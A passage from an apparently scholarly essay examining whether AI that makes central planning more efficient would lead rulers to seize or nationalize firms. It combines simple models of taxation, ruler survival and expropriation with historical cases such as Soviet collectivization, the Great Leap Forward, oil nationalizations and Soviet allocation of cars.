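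Goldfarb's argument depends on small firms getting AI about as good as large firms have. He points out that 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that workers sometimes use AI even where their firm has not adopted it. But Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, reports that by early 2026 just over 40 percent of senior leaders in American workplaces used AI frequently, about twice the share among staff who don't manage anyone.

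Goldfarb also mentions online platforms such as Amazon's marketplace, where thousands of sellers make their own business decisions, such as what to sell, while the platform handles payments and logistics. The platform can still remove sellers, so a ruler who controlled it could ruin a critic's shop without owning any of the shops.

### Efficiency and seizure

In the model, the three parties choose the form of ownership together before anyone invests, and they choose the one that gives them the most to share. The conditions on λ therefore show when central ownership is efficient, not when someone would seize control. Suppose the cafés would earn 100 under their managers, with 40 going to H, but only 90 under H, with 60 going to H. The parties would leave the cafés with the managers, who could pay H more than 20 to agree and still be better off. Someone with an army could take the cafés and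 the 60 without the managers' agreement.

He could also wait to seize the cafés until the managers had built them up. If the managers expected this, they would put less into the cafés, so the threat of seizure could reduce output before he took anything. This difference between agreement and force is a good reason to share Goldfarb's doubts about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of the firm.

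### What a ruler could do with giant firms

The model does suggest one reason why AI would make nationalization more attractive. If a ruler seizes a chain whose managers carry their knowledge in their heads, he gets the buildings, but the managers may leave or do as little as they can. If headquarters has already turned that knowledge into data and software, he gets the knowledge too. He also gets a working management hierarchy. Seizing 5,000 independent pharmacies would mean finding 5,000 obedient managers, but a single chain might need only a new chief executive.

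A ruler might do better to leave the owner in place and make the business depend on a licence. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion a year as the only licensed supplier of AI and $2 billion if it had competitors. The $8 billion difference is a rent, or income above what the company would earn in a competitive market. The owner would give up almost all of it in taxes, donations or obedience to keep the licence, and the ruler would not have to run the company. China has disciplined its largest technology companies while leaving them mostly privately owned.

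Governments may also come to rely on these profits to fund programs such as pensions, which would give them a reason not to break up a monopoly. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how a state could pay for public benefits out of AI profits and finds that this is easier when a few companies dominate, because their profits are larger. Most of the difference is between having one company and having a handful, and going from ten to twenty-five changes little. The paper warns that concentration also creates dependency and gives the companies bargaining power.

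In June 2026 President Trump said that the federal government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. A month later, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a stake of 5 percent in each leading company. A stake that small would not let the government direct a company, but it could make the government less willing to regulate, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) also raises. A safety rule that cut a company's value by $100 billion would cost the government $5 billion, so an owner might accept giving up 5 percent in return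 for protection from such rules.

Others want the state either to go much further or to stay out. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization in October, arguing that a technology this dangerous cannot be left to oligarchs. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* responds to such proposals by arguing that every major technological revolution brings demands for political control.

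Owners can also put pressure on rulers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that large firms can afford more lobbying, and that companies whose AI searches and summarizes the news influence what voters read. If a country's ministries, hospitals and police all run on one company's model, the company can threaten to withdraw it. It can also copy the model to another country, whereas an oil company cannot move a well. But its data centres stay where they are and need electricity and permits, and a ruler can arrest an owner who is still in the country.

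Bargains of this kind are old. Britain's East India Company held a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia, and from 1767 it agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. When the company ran out of money a few years later, the government lent it £1.4 million and gained a say in how it governed its Indian territories. The Crown did not take over those territories until 1858, after a rebellion.

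An AI company's bargaining power with a ruler depends largely on how many suppliers there are. A ruler who buys AI from three companies can threaten to replace any of them. The owner of a sole supplier can demand more, but could also offer the same service to a rival for power, which gives the ruler a stronger reason to nationalize the company.

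## When is the inefficiency of planning what holds a ruler back?

A giant firm with good software might be easy for a ruler to take over, but he could still leave it alone for fear that its output would fall. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) explains this kind of restraint. It shows that even a ruler who cares only about his own income would limit what he takes, because taking more shrinks the economy he takes it from.

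### A bandit who settles down

Mancur Olson got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. According to *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993), Feng taxed his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, including a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. A gang that passes through a village once has no reason to leave anything behind, but a bandit who stays wants another harvest next year, so he takes only part of this one and keeps other thieves away.

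How much he takes depends on how people respond. Suppose a country would produce 1 if the ruler took nothing, and 1 − dt if he taxed at rate t. The number d measures how strongly output falls as people work less, invest less or hide what they make. The ruler then collects t(1 − dt). This is a simple case of the model that McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, sets out, where the loss need not follow a straight line. The ruler collects the most at

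t = 1/(2d).

Above that rate, he takes a larger share of the economy but collects less.

If d is 1, the ruler's best rate is 50 percent. Output falls to 0.5, and he and the citizens get 0.25 each. If d falls to 0.625, perhaps because more of the work is done by machines, which don't produce less when the state takes what they make, his best rate rises to 80 percent. Output is again 0.5, but he now gets 0.40 and the citizens get 0.10, so his whole gain comes from them. If d fell to 0.5, he would take all the output.

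Citizens might get more roads and public order in return for higher taxes. The ruler spends on these until the last dollar brings him a dollar in taxes. At a tax rate of 50 percent, that dollar has to add $2 to national output. At 80 percent it has to add only $1.25, so he has reason to spend more. But citizens would then keep only 20 percent of output instead of 50 percent, so the extra spending would have to make the economy two and a half times as large to leave them as well off as before.

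The same losses restrain a ruling group that earns its living in the market. If d is 1, a group that earns a third of the national income does best with a tax of 25 percent, because the tax also shrinks its own businesses. A group that earns half would take nothing for itself. If d fell to 0.625, the best rates for the two groups would rise to 55 and 30 percent. So even a voting majority would have reason to take more from everyone else if taking did less damage.

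This applies only to rulers who expect to stay in power. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays $10 million a year in taxes. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last thirty years gets more by taxing it, but one who expects to last two years gets more by seizing it. A ruler can promise not to seize it, but Olson points out that no independent judge could hold him to the promise, so owners never fully believe it. They would have even less reason to believe it if AI made seizure profitable for secure rulers as well.

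### Staying in power

A ruler also has to keep his position to enjoy what he takes. In *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990), the economist Ronald Wintrobe compares two extreme kinds of dictator. A "tinpot" spends as little as he can on staying in power, to leave more for palaces and Swiss bank accounts. A "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get. According to The Independent Review (1999), dictators in Wintrobe's later book can also want both power and personal consumption.

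Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, finds that when the economy improves, tinpots reduce repression and totalitarians increase it. Growth makes people more loyal, so a tinpot can stay in power with fewer police. *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of the book, explains that a totalitarian uses the added loyalty to repress more and gain more power. If AI made a planned economy rich, a totalitarian might therefore become harsher.

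The inefficiency of planning still restrains a totalitarian ruler, who has to pay his soldiers and police out of what the country produces. But it restrains him less than it restrains a tinpot, because he values control for its own sake.

Some rulers have blocked economic growth to protect their power. The Austrian emperor Francis I refused to allow a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, use cases like his to explain why the rulers of Austria-Hungary and Russia held back industry in the early nineteenth century. Growth would have given them more to tax, but it could also have enriched rivals and brought workers together in cities, where they could organize. Acemoglu and Robinson call this fear of losing power the political replacement effect.

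In their model, a ruler compares his income with and without a new technology, each multiplied by his chance of surviving in office. Suppose the technology would raise output by 10 percent. With one set of values in the formula, a weak ruler has a 50 percent chance of surviving if he allows it and 40 percent if he blocks it, because citizens are quick to replace a ruler who keeps them poor, so he allows it. A fully entrenched ruler survives either way, so he allows it and collects the extra taxes. A moderately secure ruler has a 70 percent chance if he allows it and 80 percent if he blocks it. Allowing it is worth 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 to him and blocking it is worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.80, so he blocks it.

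A foreign threat can change this calculation, because the ruler of a backward country may lose a war and then his throne. Russia's government began building railways on a large scale only after its defeat in the Crimean War. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their reading of such cases is speculative, and it is hard to prove why an emperor refused a railway. But the cases show that a ruler may not choose the policy that would produce the most output.

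Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, criticizes Olson for assuming that a ruler's policies do not affect how long he stays in power. Debs argues that a dictator may survive because his economy does badly. He has to let officials make some economic decisions, and an official who makes them well becomes a plausible replacement. So the dictator may rotate officials through short, uncertain postings, as Mobutu did in Zaire, even though this leaves them little reason to improve anything.

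An AI planner could free the ruler from this dilemma, because software that runs the steel industry well does not become a political rival, though the people who control the software might. AI could then make taking over the economy safer for the ruler as well as less wasteful. A study of the efficiency penalty alone would miss the gain in safety.

### When would a takeover pay?

A simple illustration combines income and survival. Suppose private firms would produce 1, and the ruler can get 0.3 of that in taxes and favours. If he takes over the firms, he gets 0.5 of what they produce, but they produce only 1 − k, where k is the efficiency penalty. If he loses power he gets nothing. He takes over if

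(chance of survival under command) × 0.5 × (1 − k) > (chance of survival under markets) × 0.3.

These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to give the ruler a larger share under command. Mises Review, a libertarian publication, summarizes Olson's account of how Stalin took more than ordinary taxes could have raised. The state paid workers little more than subsistence for their normal hours and kept the rest of what they produced. It let them keep most of what they earned in overtime, so they still had a reason to work harder. A government that leaves wages to private employers cannot easily do this.

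The table shows what four rulers would do if AI cut the penalty from 30 percent to 5 percent. Their countries are identical except in how a takeover would affect the ruler's chance of staying in power.

| Chance of survival under markets | Chance of survival under command | Takes over if the penalty is below | With a 30 percent penalty | With a 5 percent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 40 percent | Takes over | Takes over |
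| 0.9 | 0.6 | 10 percent | Leaves firms private | Takes over |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | No level is low enough | Leaves firms private | Leaves firms private |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | About 49 percent | Takes over | Takes over |

AI changes the decision of only one of these rulers, the one whose chance of survival would fall from 0.9 to 0.6 after a takeover. With a 30 percent penalty, a takeover is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21 to him, while leaving the firms private is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If AI cuts the penalty to 5 percent, the takeover is worth 0.285, so he takes the firms over. If AI cuts it only to 15 percent, the takeover is worth 0.255, and he still leaves them private.

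The ruler whose chance of staying in power would fall to 0.5 would not take over the economy unless planning produced over 8 percent more than markets. The ruler whose chance would rise from 0.8 to 0.95, perhaps because private owners are funding his opponents, would take over even if doing so destroyed nearly half the country's output.

With these shares, cutting the penalty from 30 to 5 percent changes a ruler's decision only if he would lose between about 14 and 37 percent of his chance of survival by taking over the economy. A ruler who would lose less takes over even when the penalty is 30 percent, and one who would lose more doesn't take over even when it is 5 percent. Nobody knows how many real rulers fall within that range, and the range would change with different shares.

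The formula leaves out the wish for control for its own sake and what happens to rulers who fall. Debs notes that dictators who lose office are much more likely than democratic leaders to end up in exile, in prison or dead. A ruler who expects this will give survival more weight than the formula does, so a risky takeover will appeal to him less.

### The objection that efficiency was never the obstacle

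A binding constraint is an obstacle whose removal would change what a ruler does. In the illustration, the efficiency penalty is a binding constraint for one ruler out of four. A sceptic could argue that hardly any real rulers are like him, so making planning efficient would cause few takeovers.

The economist Daron Acemoglu came close to this view in a 2023 Project Syndicate column. He argued that even if AI could do all the calculation that markets do, which he doubted, the concentration of power would still be a major concern. His example was the famine of the early 1930s, which killed five million Ukrainians. In his account, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, so a better calculation of who needed grain would not have saved them.

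Acemoglu was discussing what a ruler does once he controls the economy, not why he takes control. Still, the famine suggests that Stalin would accept enormous losses, so it is hard to believe that a modest efficiency penalty would have restrained him. Better information might also have helped him find the grain that peasants had hidden, so even if AI doesn't cause a takeover, it could make one worse for the people under it.

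One claim within the objection is that rulers who want control take it even when it harms the economy. Stalin forced peasants into collective farms although farm output fell. Losses may even suit a ruler if they fall on his rivals. *Political Economy Lectures 13 and 14* (Acemoglu, 2017) lists three reasons why a ruling elite might tax the middle class heavily: to raise revenue, to shift the prices of inputs such as labour in its favour, and to consolidate its power. An elite that wants to consolidate its power may gain from making the middle class poorer, even if the tax raises no revenue.

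To support this claim, historians would need to show that rulers expected a large economic loss and took control anyway. A fall in output after a takeover is not enough to show this, because the ruler may have believed planning would outperform markets. Diaries, forecasts and warnings from his economists would be better evidence. Rulers who loosened control once they saw the damage would count against the claim, unless they did so because they feared a revolt. If the claim is right, AI would do little to increase the number of command economies, but it could make existing ones richer and their rulers harder to remove.

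Another claim is that many rulers hold back for political reasons and would do so even if planning were perfect. A president may owe his position to the officers and businessmen who own the firms, and they may resist a takeover. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, review research on why wasteful arrangements last and conclude that such arrangements often protect the income and power of a small elite. They add that a dictator may want to give up some power, because secure owners would invest more, but keep it for fear that one concession will lead to others and finally to his removal.

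One way to test this claim is to look at industries that the state can run with little loss of efficiency. Running an oilfield may require less detailed knowledge of customers than running a restaurant. If a ruler nationalizes the oil but leaves the restaurants private, efficiency may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole reason, because oil also brings in far more money and its owners can't move it abroad. A fairer test would compare two rulers with similar oilfields, only one of whom depends on the private owners for support. If only the ruler who doesn't depend on them nationalizes, the political explanation looks stronger.

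Research on the press gives some evidence against the political explanation. Egorov and Sonin report that dictatorships with more oil allow less media freedom, while democracies show no such pattern. They explain that a dictator without oil needs officials who do their jobs, and newspapers help him find out which ones do. A dictator with oil can censor the papers and accept worse government. This suggests that some rulers give up control when they need a productive economy. However, the evidence is about control of newspapers rather than factories, and oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways.

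A sceptic can also argue that a ruler doesn't need to plan the economy, because he can control private owners through licences, loans and threats. Nazi Germany directed much of its economy while leaving most firms in private hands. Evidence for this argument would be owners who followed a ruler's wishes at their own expense and stopped funding his opponents. If owners instead hid their profits or moved money abroad until the ruler nationalized their firms, indirect control was not enough.

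AI could make indirect control more effective, because a government that can read every invoice can more easily tax and threaten firms' owners. Suppose this raised the ruler's share of private output from 0.3 to 0.48, and that he would be equally safe whether or not he took over the firms. Taking them over would give him 0.475 with a 5 percent penalty, so he would do slightly better to leave them private. If AI had improved only planning, his share of private output would have stayed at 0.3, and he would have gained by taking over the firms.

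## Why did rulers collectivize and nationalize when it cost them output?

Stalin's takeover of Soviet farming may be evidence that the inefficiency of planning does not hold rulers back. In the late 1920s about 25 million peasant households worked the land and decided for themselves how much grain to sell. Within a decade nearly all of them belonged to collective farms, which had to deliver grain to the state at prices the state set. During that decade harvests fell and millions of people starved. How strong this evidence is depends largely on whether Stalin expected output to fall, because a ruler who destroys output by mistake has not chosen to give it up for control.

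### The grain crisis

Under the New Economic Policy, which began in 1921, peasants could sell to state buyers or private traders. In the autumn of 1927 they sold the state much less grain than it needed to feed the cities. Historical Materialism's *Revisiting the Peasant Question* attributes this to bad weather. *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014) explains that factory goods had also become expensive relative to food, so peasants ate more of what they grew and sold less.

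From January 1928 Stalin's faction sent officials to take grain at gunpoint from the better-off peasants, the kulaks. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, and Alexei Rykov, the premier, opposed him. Bukharin wanted to pay more for grain and let industry grow more slowly. In July 1928 he told a colleague privately that Stalin's policy would lead to uprisings, which Stalin would have to drown in blood. That month Stalin told the Central Committee that peasants would have to pay a kind of tribute, through low grain prices and high prices for factory goods, so that industry could grow quickly.

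Stalin cared about how much grain left the farm. He had published figures that spring showing that poor and middling peasants sold about 11 percent of their grain, while collective and state farms sold 47 percent. At those rates, a village that grew 100 tonnes would sell 11, but if collectivization cut its harvest to 75 tonnes, it would sell about 35. The comparison was unreliable because collective and state farms then grew less than 2 percent of the country's grain, but it shows why a fall in output might not have deterred him.

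The general collectivization campaign began in late 1929, after Stalin had defeated Bukharin. Officials made peasants hand over their land, animals and tools. They also expelled the kulaks, which affected about a million households, or five to six million people. The state exiled many of them and executed others. Peasants slaughtered their livestock rather than give it up. The number of working horses fell from about 27 million in 1928 to 16 million by the middle of 1933, and new tractors replaced at most half of the lost power.

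### What Stalin expected and what he knew

The archives suggest that Stalin expected collectivization to raise output. *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006) relies on the secret decisions and letters of the Soviet leaders, who from 1929 assumed that machines would replace horses within a few years and that most peasants would support collective farming. As late as the summer of 1931, Stalin believed that a record harvest was coming. Before that year's crisis, he did not consider the possibility of mass hunger and would have dismissed talk of it as counter-revolutionary propaganda.

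By the summer of 1932 there had been two bad harvests in a row, and textile workers had rioted over cuts in their bread ration. The government lowered its target for grain collection from the 1932 harvest from 23.5 million tonnes to 19.6 million, and collected 18.5 million. It exported 1.8 million tonnes instead of the planned 6.2 million. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, issued 35 secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, so by then it certainly knew that people there were starving.

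Stalin also made the famine worse. In August 1932 he pushed through the death penalty for stealing grain. He blamed the peasants for the famine and made no effort to get foreign aid, which had saved many lives in the famine of 1921–22. Even the reduced exports, 1.8 million tonnes of grain, could have fed nine million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

Davies and Wheatcroft find no evidence that Stalin set out to starve anyone. They were answering the economist Michael Ellman, who thinks Stalin used starvation as a weapon against the peasants. The historian Robert Conquest took a middle position. He wrote to Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that Stalin did not inflict the famine on purpose and could have prevented it, but instead put other Soviet interests first.

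Naumenko argues in *Stalin's Famine* that the Soviet Union had enough grain to prevent mass starvation, and puts the death toll at 6 to 10 million. The 1932 harvest was almost twice that of 1921 and about the same as that of 1936, when no famine followed. Ukraine's harvest was low, but it would have kept people alive if the government had not taken more than 40 percent of it. Within Ukraine, more people died in districts that officials had collectivized more heavily, even when weather and past harvests were similar. Davies and Wheatcroft argue that the shortage was real and that townspeople went hungry too. Both could be right, since a country can be short of food and still have enough to keep everyone alive if it shares what it has.

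Daron Acemoglu's view that Stalin had enough information therefore fits the last months of the famine better than the decision to collectivize. At the 1932 harvest, Stalin still claimed that the country had grown more grain than in 1931, and he took the shortfall in deliveries as proof that peasants were hiding grain. An accurate forecast in 1929 might have dissuaded him from collectivizing, if he had believed it.

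### Why he did it

Stalin wanted grain to feed industrial workers and pay for foreign machinery, and collectivization supplied it. The state collected about 11 million tonnes from the 1928 harvest and 18.5 million from the smaller 1932 harvest. The state's share of the harvest rose enough to make up for a large loss of efficiency.

Industry gained less from this than the tonnages suggest, because the state had to replace the dead horses with tractors, which took half of the country's high-quality steel in 1932. Harrison, in *Primary Accumulation in the Soviet Transition*, concludes that industry apparently gained more from the workers than from the products it drew in from outside, and he counts substantial economic losses among the unintended results. Goldman, in *Blood on the Red Banner*, nevertheless thinks the state's need to accumulate capital connects collectivization with the political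 struggles before it and the Terror after it.

Stalin could have paid more for the crop, as Bukharin proposed. He took the farms instead, and fear of the peasants' independence explains this better than the need for grain does. In 1927 the peasants had upset the government's plans just by keeping grain at home. Collective farms took that choice away because, as Naumenko points out, officials can search one granary more easily than a hundred households. Exiling the most capable farmers was bad for output, but it removed the people a village might have followed. In August 1932 Stalin wrote to a close associate, "We may lose Ukraine". Ukraine had a fifth of the Soviet population and at least 40 percent of the famine deaths. *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* finds that areas with more ethnic Ukrainians had resisted collectivization more before the famine and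 lost more people in it. The paper interprets this as the regime targeting Ukrainians to control grain production, rather than to exterminate them.

Ideology also mattered, mostly because rulers who believed that big mechanized farms were more productive, and that only kulaks opposed them, expected to lose little by taking control. Still, the Bolsheviks believed in large farms throughout the 1920s but left the peasants alone until grain ran short.

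After the famine, the government made its quotas more predictable and let families keep gardens and a few animals and sell what they had left over, but it did not give back the farms. Stalin knew by then how much damage collectivization had done, so his decision to keep the collectives is better evidence that he would accept such damage for the sake of control than his decision to create them. The evidence is imperfect because the collectives also kept supplying him with cheap grain.

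### What collectivization did for growth

To estimate how the Soviet economy would have grown without collectivization, the economic historian Robert Allen built a simulation of about fifty equations for his 2003 book *Farm to Factory*. *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution* summarizes it. Allen varied the share of the country's machinery and materials that went back into the industries that made them, then compared collectivized farming with a continuation of the New Economic Policy. The table gives the simulated national output for 1939, in billions of 1937 rubles. Actual output was 201 billion in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939.

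| Share of machinery and materials put back into heavy industry | With collectivization | Without collectivization |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 270 | 285 |
| 12 percent | 294 | 304 |
| 17 percent | 322 | 324 |
| 23 percent | 365 | 348 |

Collectivization raises output only in the last row, which is closest to what Stalin did. It adds 5 percent there because it drove people off the land and into factories faster. Concentrating on heavy industry and letting factories hire more workers than was profitable each add about 20 percent. Collectivization also lowered consumption per head. The 5 percent is worth about 16 billion rubles, but the simulation misses actual 1939 output by about 20 billion, so the model cannot show that collectivization raised output.

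Cheremukhin and colleagues measure how far an economy is from a market without obstacles, in which workers would move from farms to factories until another move added nothing to the value of output. They call the gap a wedge. In Tsarist Russia it was equivalent to a tax of 1,050 percent on moving labour into industry, and they trace about half of it to a lack of competition among industrial firms. The wedge shrank under Stalin. Between 1928 and 1939 agriculture's share of the workforce fell by about 25 percentage points, and the change in the part of the wedge linked to monopoly accounts for 4.2 of the 4.4 percentage points of annual growth in output per head. Falling productivity in industry took away almost 3 points a year over the same period.

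The published version, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2017), reached the same overall finding that Soviet policy moved resources into industry and then used them badly. One of them, Sergei Guriev, said in the interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* that the Soviet economy only slightly outperformed the Tsarist trend, and that continuing the New Economic Policy without collectivization would have done substantially better.

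The method has trouble isolating the effect of collectivization, because the same part of the wedge shrinks whether factories hire more people or collective farms hold down peasants' pay. The Tsarist trend is also a guess about how Russia would have developed without the war or the revolution. Still, Allen and Guriev both conclude that Stalin could have industrialized without collectivizing, even though Allen admires Soviet growth far more than Guriev does.

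### China's Great Leap

In 1956 Mao Zedong criticized the Soviet leaders for squeezing their peasants too hard. Two years later, in the Great Leap Forward, his government merged China's collective farms into communes of thousands of households and sent millions of farm workers to make steel and dig canals. Local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real one was about 200 million, and demanded grain from the villages based on the inflated reports. The famine that followed was the deadliest of the twentieth century, and Stalin's was the second deadliest.

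In 1958 Mao was misinformed, largely because officials were afraid to give him bad news. But in July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the damage the Great Leap Forward was doing. Mao may not have believed Peng, but he treated the warning as a challenge to his authority. He dismissed Peng, began a campaign against people who shared his doubts, and continued the Leap. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes that year and below 150 million the next, before the government began to retreat from the policy.

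### When governments seize oil

Many more nationalizations took place in the oil industry, which a few Western companies known as the Seven Sisters once dominated. From the 1950s, governments took over these companies' operations, mostly in the Middle East and Africa, and the takeovers peaked in the 1970s. State-owned companies now control about 90 percent of oil and gas reserves, according to the Texas National Security Review (2021).

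In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) found that governments around the world were more likely to nationalize oil between 1960 and 2006 when prices were high and political institutions were weak. An invented example shows why a government might do this even if it runs the field badly. Suppose a foreign company produces 10 million barrels a year at a cost of $10 each and pays the government a fixed $100 million a year. Whatever the oil price, the state could produce only 8 million barrels, 20 percent less, at the same cost per barrel. When oil sells for $20, the state would make $80 million by running the field itself, so it leaves the company alone. When oil sells for $60, the state would make $400 million, so it seizes the field.

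At $60 the company would earn $500 million before paying the government, so it could offer the government $450 million and leave both sides better off than a seizure would. In an earlier version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin 2008), the deal fails because the company cannot commit to paying high taxes and the government cannot commit to leaving the company alone.

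VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism* reports that the pattern also appears when researchers compare each country with itself over time, whether they measure institutions by democracy or by the limits on a ruler's power. The pattern therefore can't be explained by some countries being more prone to seizures than others. A political crisis that both weakens institutions and leads to a seizure could still explain it. The results also cover only when governments seized oil, not how much output was lost afterwards.

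The political scientist Paasha Mahdavi (2014) argued that leaders nationalize to raise revenue while limiting drawbacks such as foreign retaliation. His later book focuses more on their fear of losing power, as UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States* explains. As in Olson's example of the factory, a ruler who may soon lose power has more reason to seize a company.

One chapter of *Power Grab* (2020) compares Iran with Saudi Arabia. In the late 1940s both governments learned that other oil producers were getting better terms from foreign companies. The strong Saudi regime left its oil in private hands in 1949, while the weak Iranian regime nationalized in 1951. Another chapter uses data on national oil companies around the world and finds that nationalization increased the state's share of oil revenue and made both leaders and their regimes more likely to stay in power.

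Iran does not fit that last finding well. Britain organized a boycott, Iran's oil exports almost stopped, and a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, in 1953. The average effect is also hard to measure. Mahdavi notes in a short account for Harvard that over a quarter of the major oil-producing countries nationalized between 1968 and 1978. Oil prices quadrupled in the middle of that decade, so leaders who nationalized then might have lasted longer anyway. But if insecure leaders are more likely to nationalize, a simple comparison would understate how much nationalizing helps them.

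A reviewer for War on the Rocks complains that the book barely tests its theory on anything except oil. That matters when applying the theory to a ruler who is considering taking over a whole economy. An oilfield usually has a foreign owner with few allies in the country, and its oil sells on a world market, so the government can take it without planning the rest of the economy.

### Seizing property to win allies

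Rulers may gain more from some seizures than the property itself. In Latin America between 1950 and 2002, dictators who took land, natural resources or banks tended to stay in power longer than those who did not (Albertus and Menaldo, 2012, *If You're Against Them You're With Us*).

Their explanation starts with the group that puts a dictator in power, such as a circle of army officers. The officers worry that he will abandon them and ally himself with the old elite of landowners and bankers. He can promise not to, but a disloyal dictator would promise the same thing. If he seizes the elite's property, he makes them his enemies, so the officers can believe him. *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, the appendix that sets this out formally, finds that when a dictator would lose too much by seizing property, even a loyal one will not do it, and the officers cannot tell him from a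 disloyal one. As his losses from seizure fall relative to his gains, a loyal dictator seizes the property and proves his loyalty.

A smaller efficiency penalty would therefore lead to more seizures in this model. The seizures could remain just as strong a proof to the officers, who are convinced because the dictator has lost the elite as a possible ally. Better planning would not change that loss.

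Peru both supports this explanation and shows its limits. General Juan Velasco took power in a coup in 1968, seized a foreign oil company within days, and began breaking up the great estates the next year. His fellow officers overthrew him in 1975. Across the region, dictators who seized estates may have lasted longer because they already had the firm hold on power needed to take on the landowners. They might have lasted just as long without touching the estates.

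### Who paid knowingly?

Stalin in 1929 and Mao in 1958 expected larger harvests, so neither decision shows a ruler giving up output for control. Their later decisions are better evidence, because by then both men could see at least some of the damage. Stalin kept the collective farms after the famine, and Mao continued the Great Leap Forward after purging Peng Dehuai, who had criticized it. But changing course would have meant admitting a huge failure, which may have stopped them as much as any wish for control.

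Most governments that seized oil expected more revenue for themselves, even if the country produced less oil. Latin American dictators who broke up estates may have accepted poorer harvests in return for the loyalty of their officers. That would be the clearest case of a ruler giving up output for political control, but Albertus and Menaldo measure how long these rulers stayed in power, not what they expected to happen to the farms.

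Nearly all of these are also cases in which the ruler went ahead. A list of seizures leaves out any rulers who left farms and factories alone because they expected output to fall. The Saudi king who left his oil with an American company may have been one of them, and his decision is as relevant as the seizure in Iran.

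## What did Soviet planning produce, and why was it expected to overtake the United States?

Collectivization cut the harvest but gave the Soviet state more grain. Planned industry also served the state better than consumers. By 1961 the Soviet Union produced about half as much as the United States, had nuclear weapons and had put the first man into space, yet its citizens queued for meat and shoes. When supplies ran short, planners usually let consumers go without.

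### Who went short

When output fell short, Soviet planners supplied arms plants and heavy industry (which includes steel, coal, power and machinery) first. Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 40 tonnes to a tank plant, 40 to a maker of machine tools and 20 to a refrigerator plant, but a furnace breaks down and the mill makes only 90 tonnes. The tank plant and the toolmaker would still get 40 tonnes each, and the refrigerator plant would get 10. This would halve the supply of refrigerators, whereas sharing the loss equally would have cut each customer's steel by 10 percent.

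Money budgets had a similar effect. Harrison (2003) points out in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* that supply plans could not determine who got goods such as fuel, building materials and furniture, because the army, firms and households could all use them. The leaders therefore fixed budgets for investment and for the armed forces, and households got what remained. Stalin and his closest associates seem to have spent much more time on these budgets than on the supply plans.

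The CIA's *Construction of Soviet Gross National Product Accounts for 1950-55* estimated that in 1951 almost four-sevenths of Soviet output went to consumption, almost two-sevenths to investment and most of the remaining seventh to defence. Other Western estimates put household consumption higher, at 64 percent of output in 1950, down from 73 percent in 1928, and show it falling further to 55 percent in 1980.

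Defence is the most disputed share of Soviet output. For 1980 the official Soviet budget reported defence spending of 17 billion rubles, or 2.8 percent of output. Figures that the government released in 1989 imply 7.9 percent, and most of the Western estimates that Harrison compares lie between 13 and 17 percent. The government had hidden weapons purchases under spending on the civilian economy. In the 1970s the CIA learned of a Soviet figure for 1970 that was more than twice its own estimate, and it raised the estimate. By 1983 it put the Soviet share at about 14 percent, compared with 7 percent in the United States.

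### Molotov's cars

People with the right connections could bypass the plan. In 1933 nearly every organization wanted cars and trucks, partly because so many horses had died during collectivization. The government distributed most vehicles through quarterly plans, which gave 45 percent to farming and the food industry, 18 percent to heavy industry, 14 percent to the army and 2 percent to light industry, which made consumer goods such as clothes. But anyone could petition a three-man commission headed by the premier, Vyacheslav Molotov. *Commissars and cars* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2003) analysed 557 of these petitions, nearly all the surviving civilian petitions from that year.

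They compared two explanations of how the commission chose. If it wanted output, it should have favoured petitioners who had planners' support or gave good economic reasons. If it wanted loyalty, it should have favoured the party, the police, famous people and personal acquaintances.

The loyalty explanation fit the evidence much better. Petitioners were most likely to succeed if they were famous, had a top leader's support, or signed in their own name instead of their organization's. Economic arguments and support from planners did not help, and petitioners who showed that they had the money or the right to buy a vehicle did worse. The party accounted for 3 percent of the vehicles requested but 12.5 percent of those granted. Molotov's transport adviser often did not pass on the petitioners' calculations of what they needed.

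Among petitioners with reasonable credentials, success in getting a vehicle was close to random. Lazarev and Gregory think this suited the rulers, because a gift wins loyalty only if the giver could have refused it. Fixed rules would have entitled petitioners to the vehicles.

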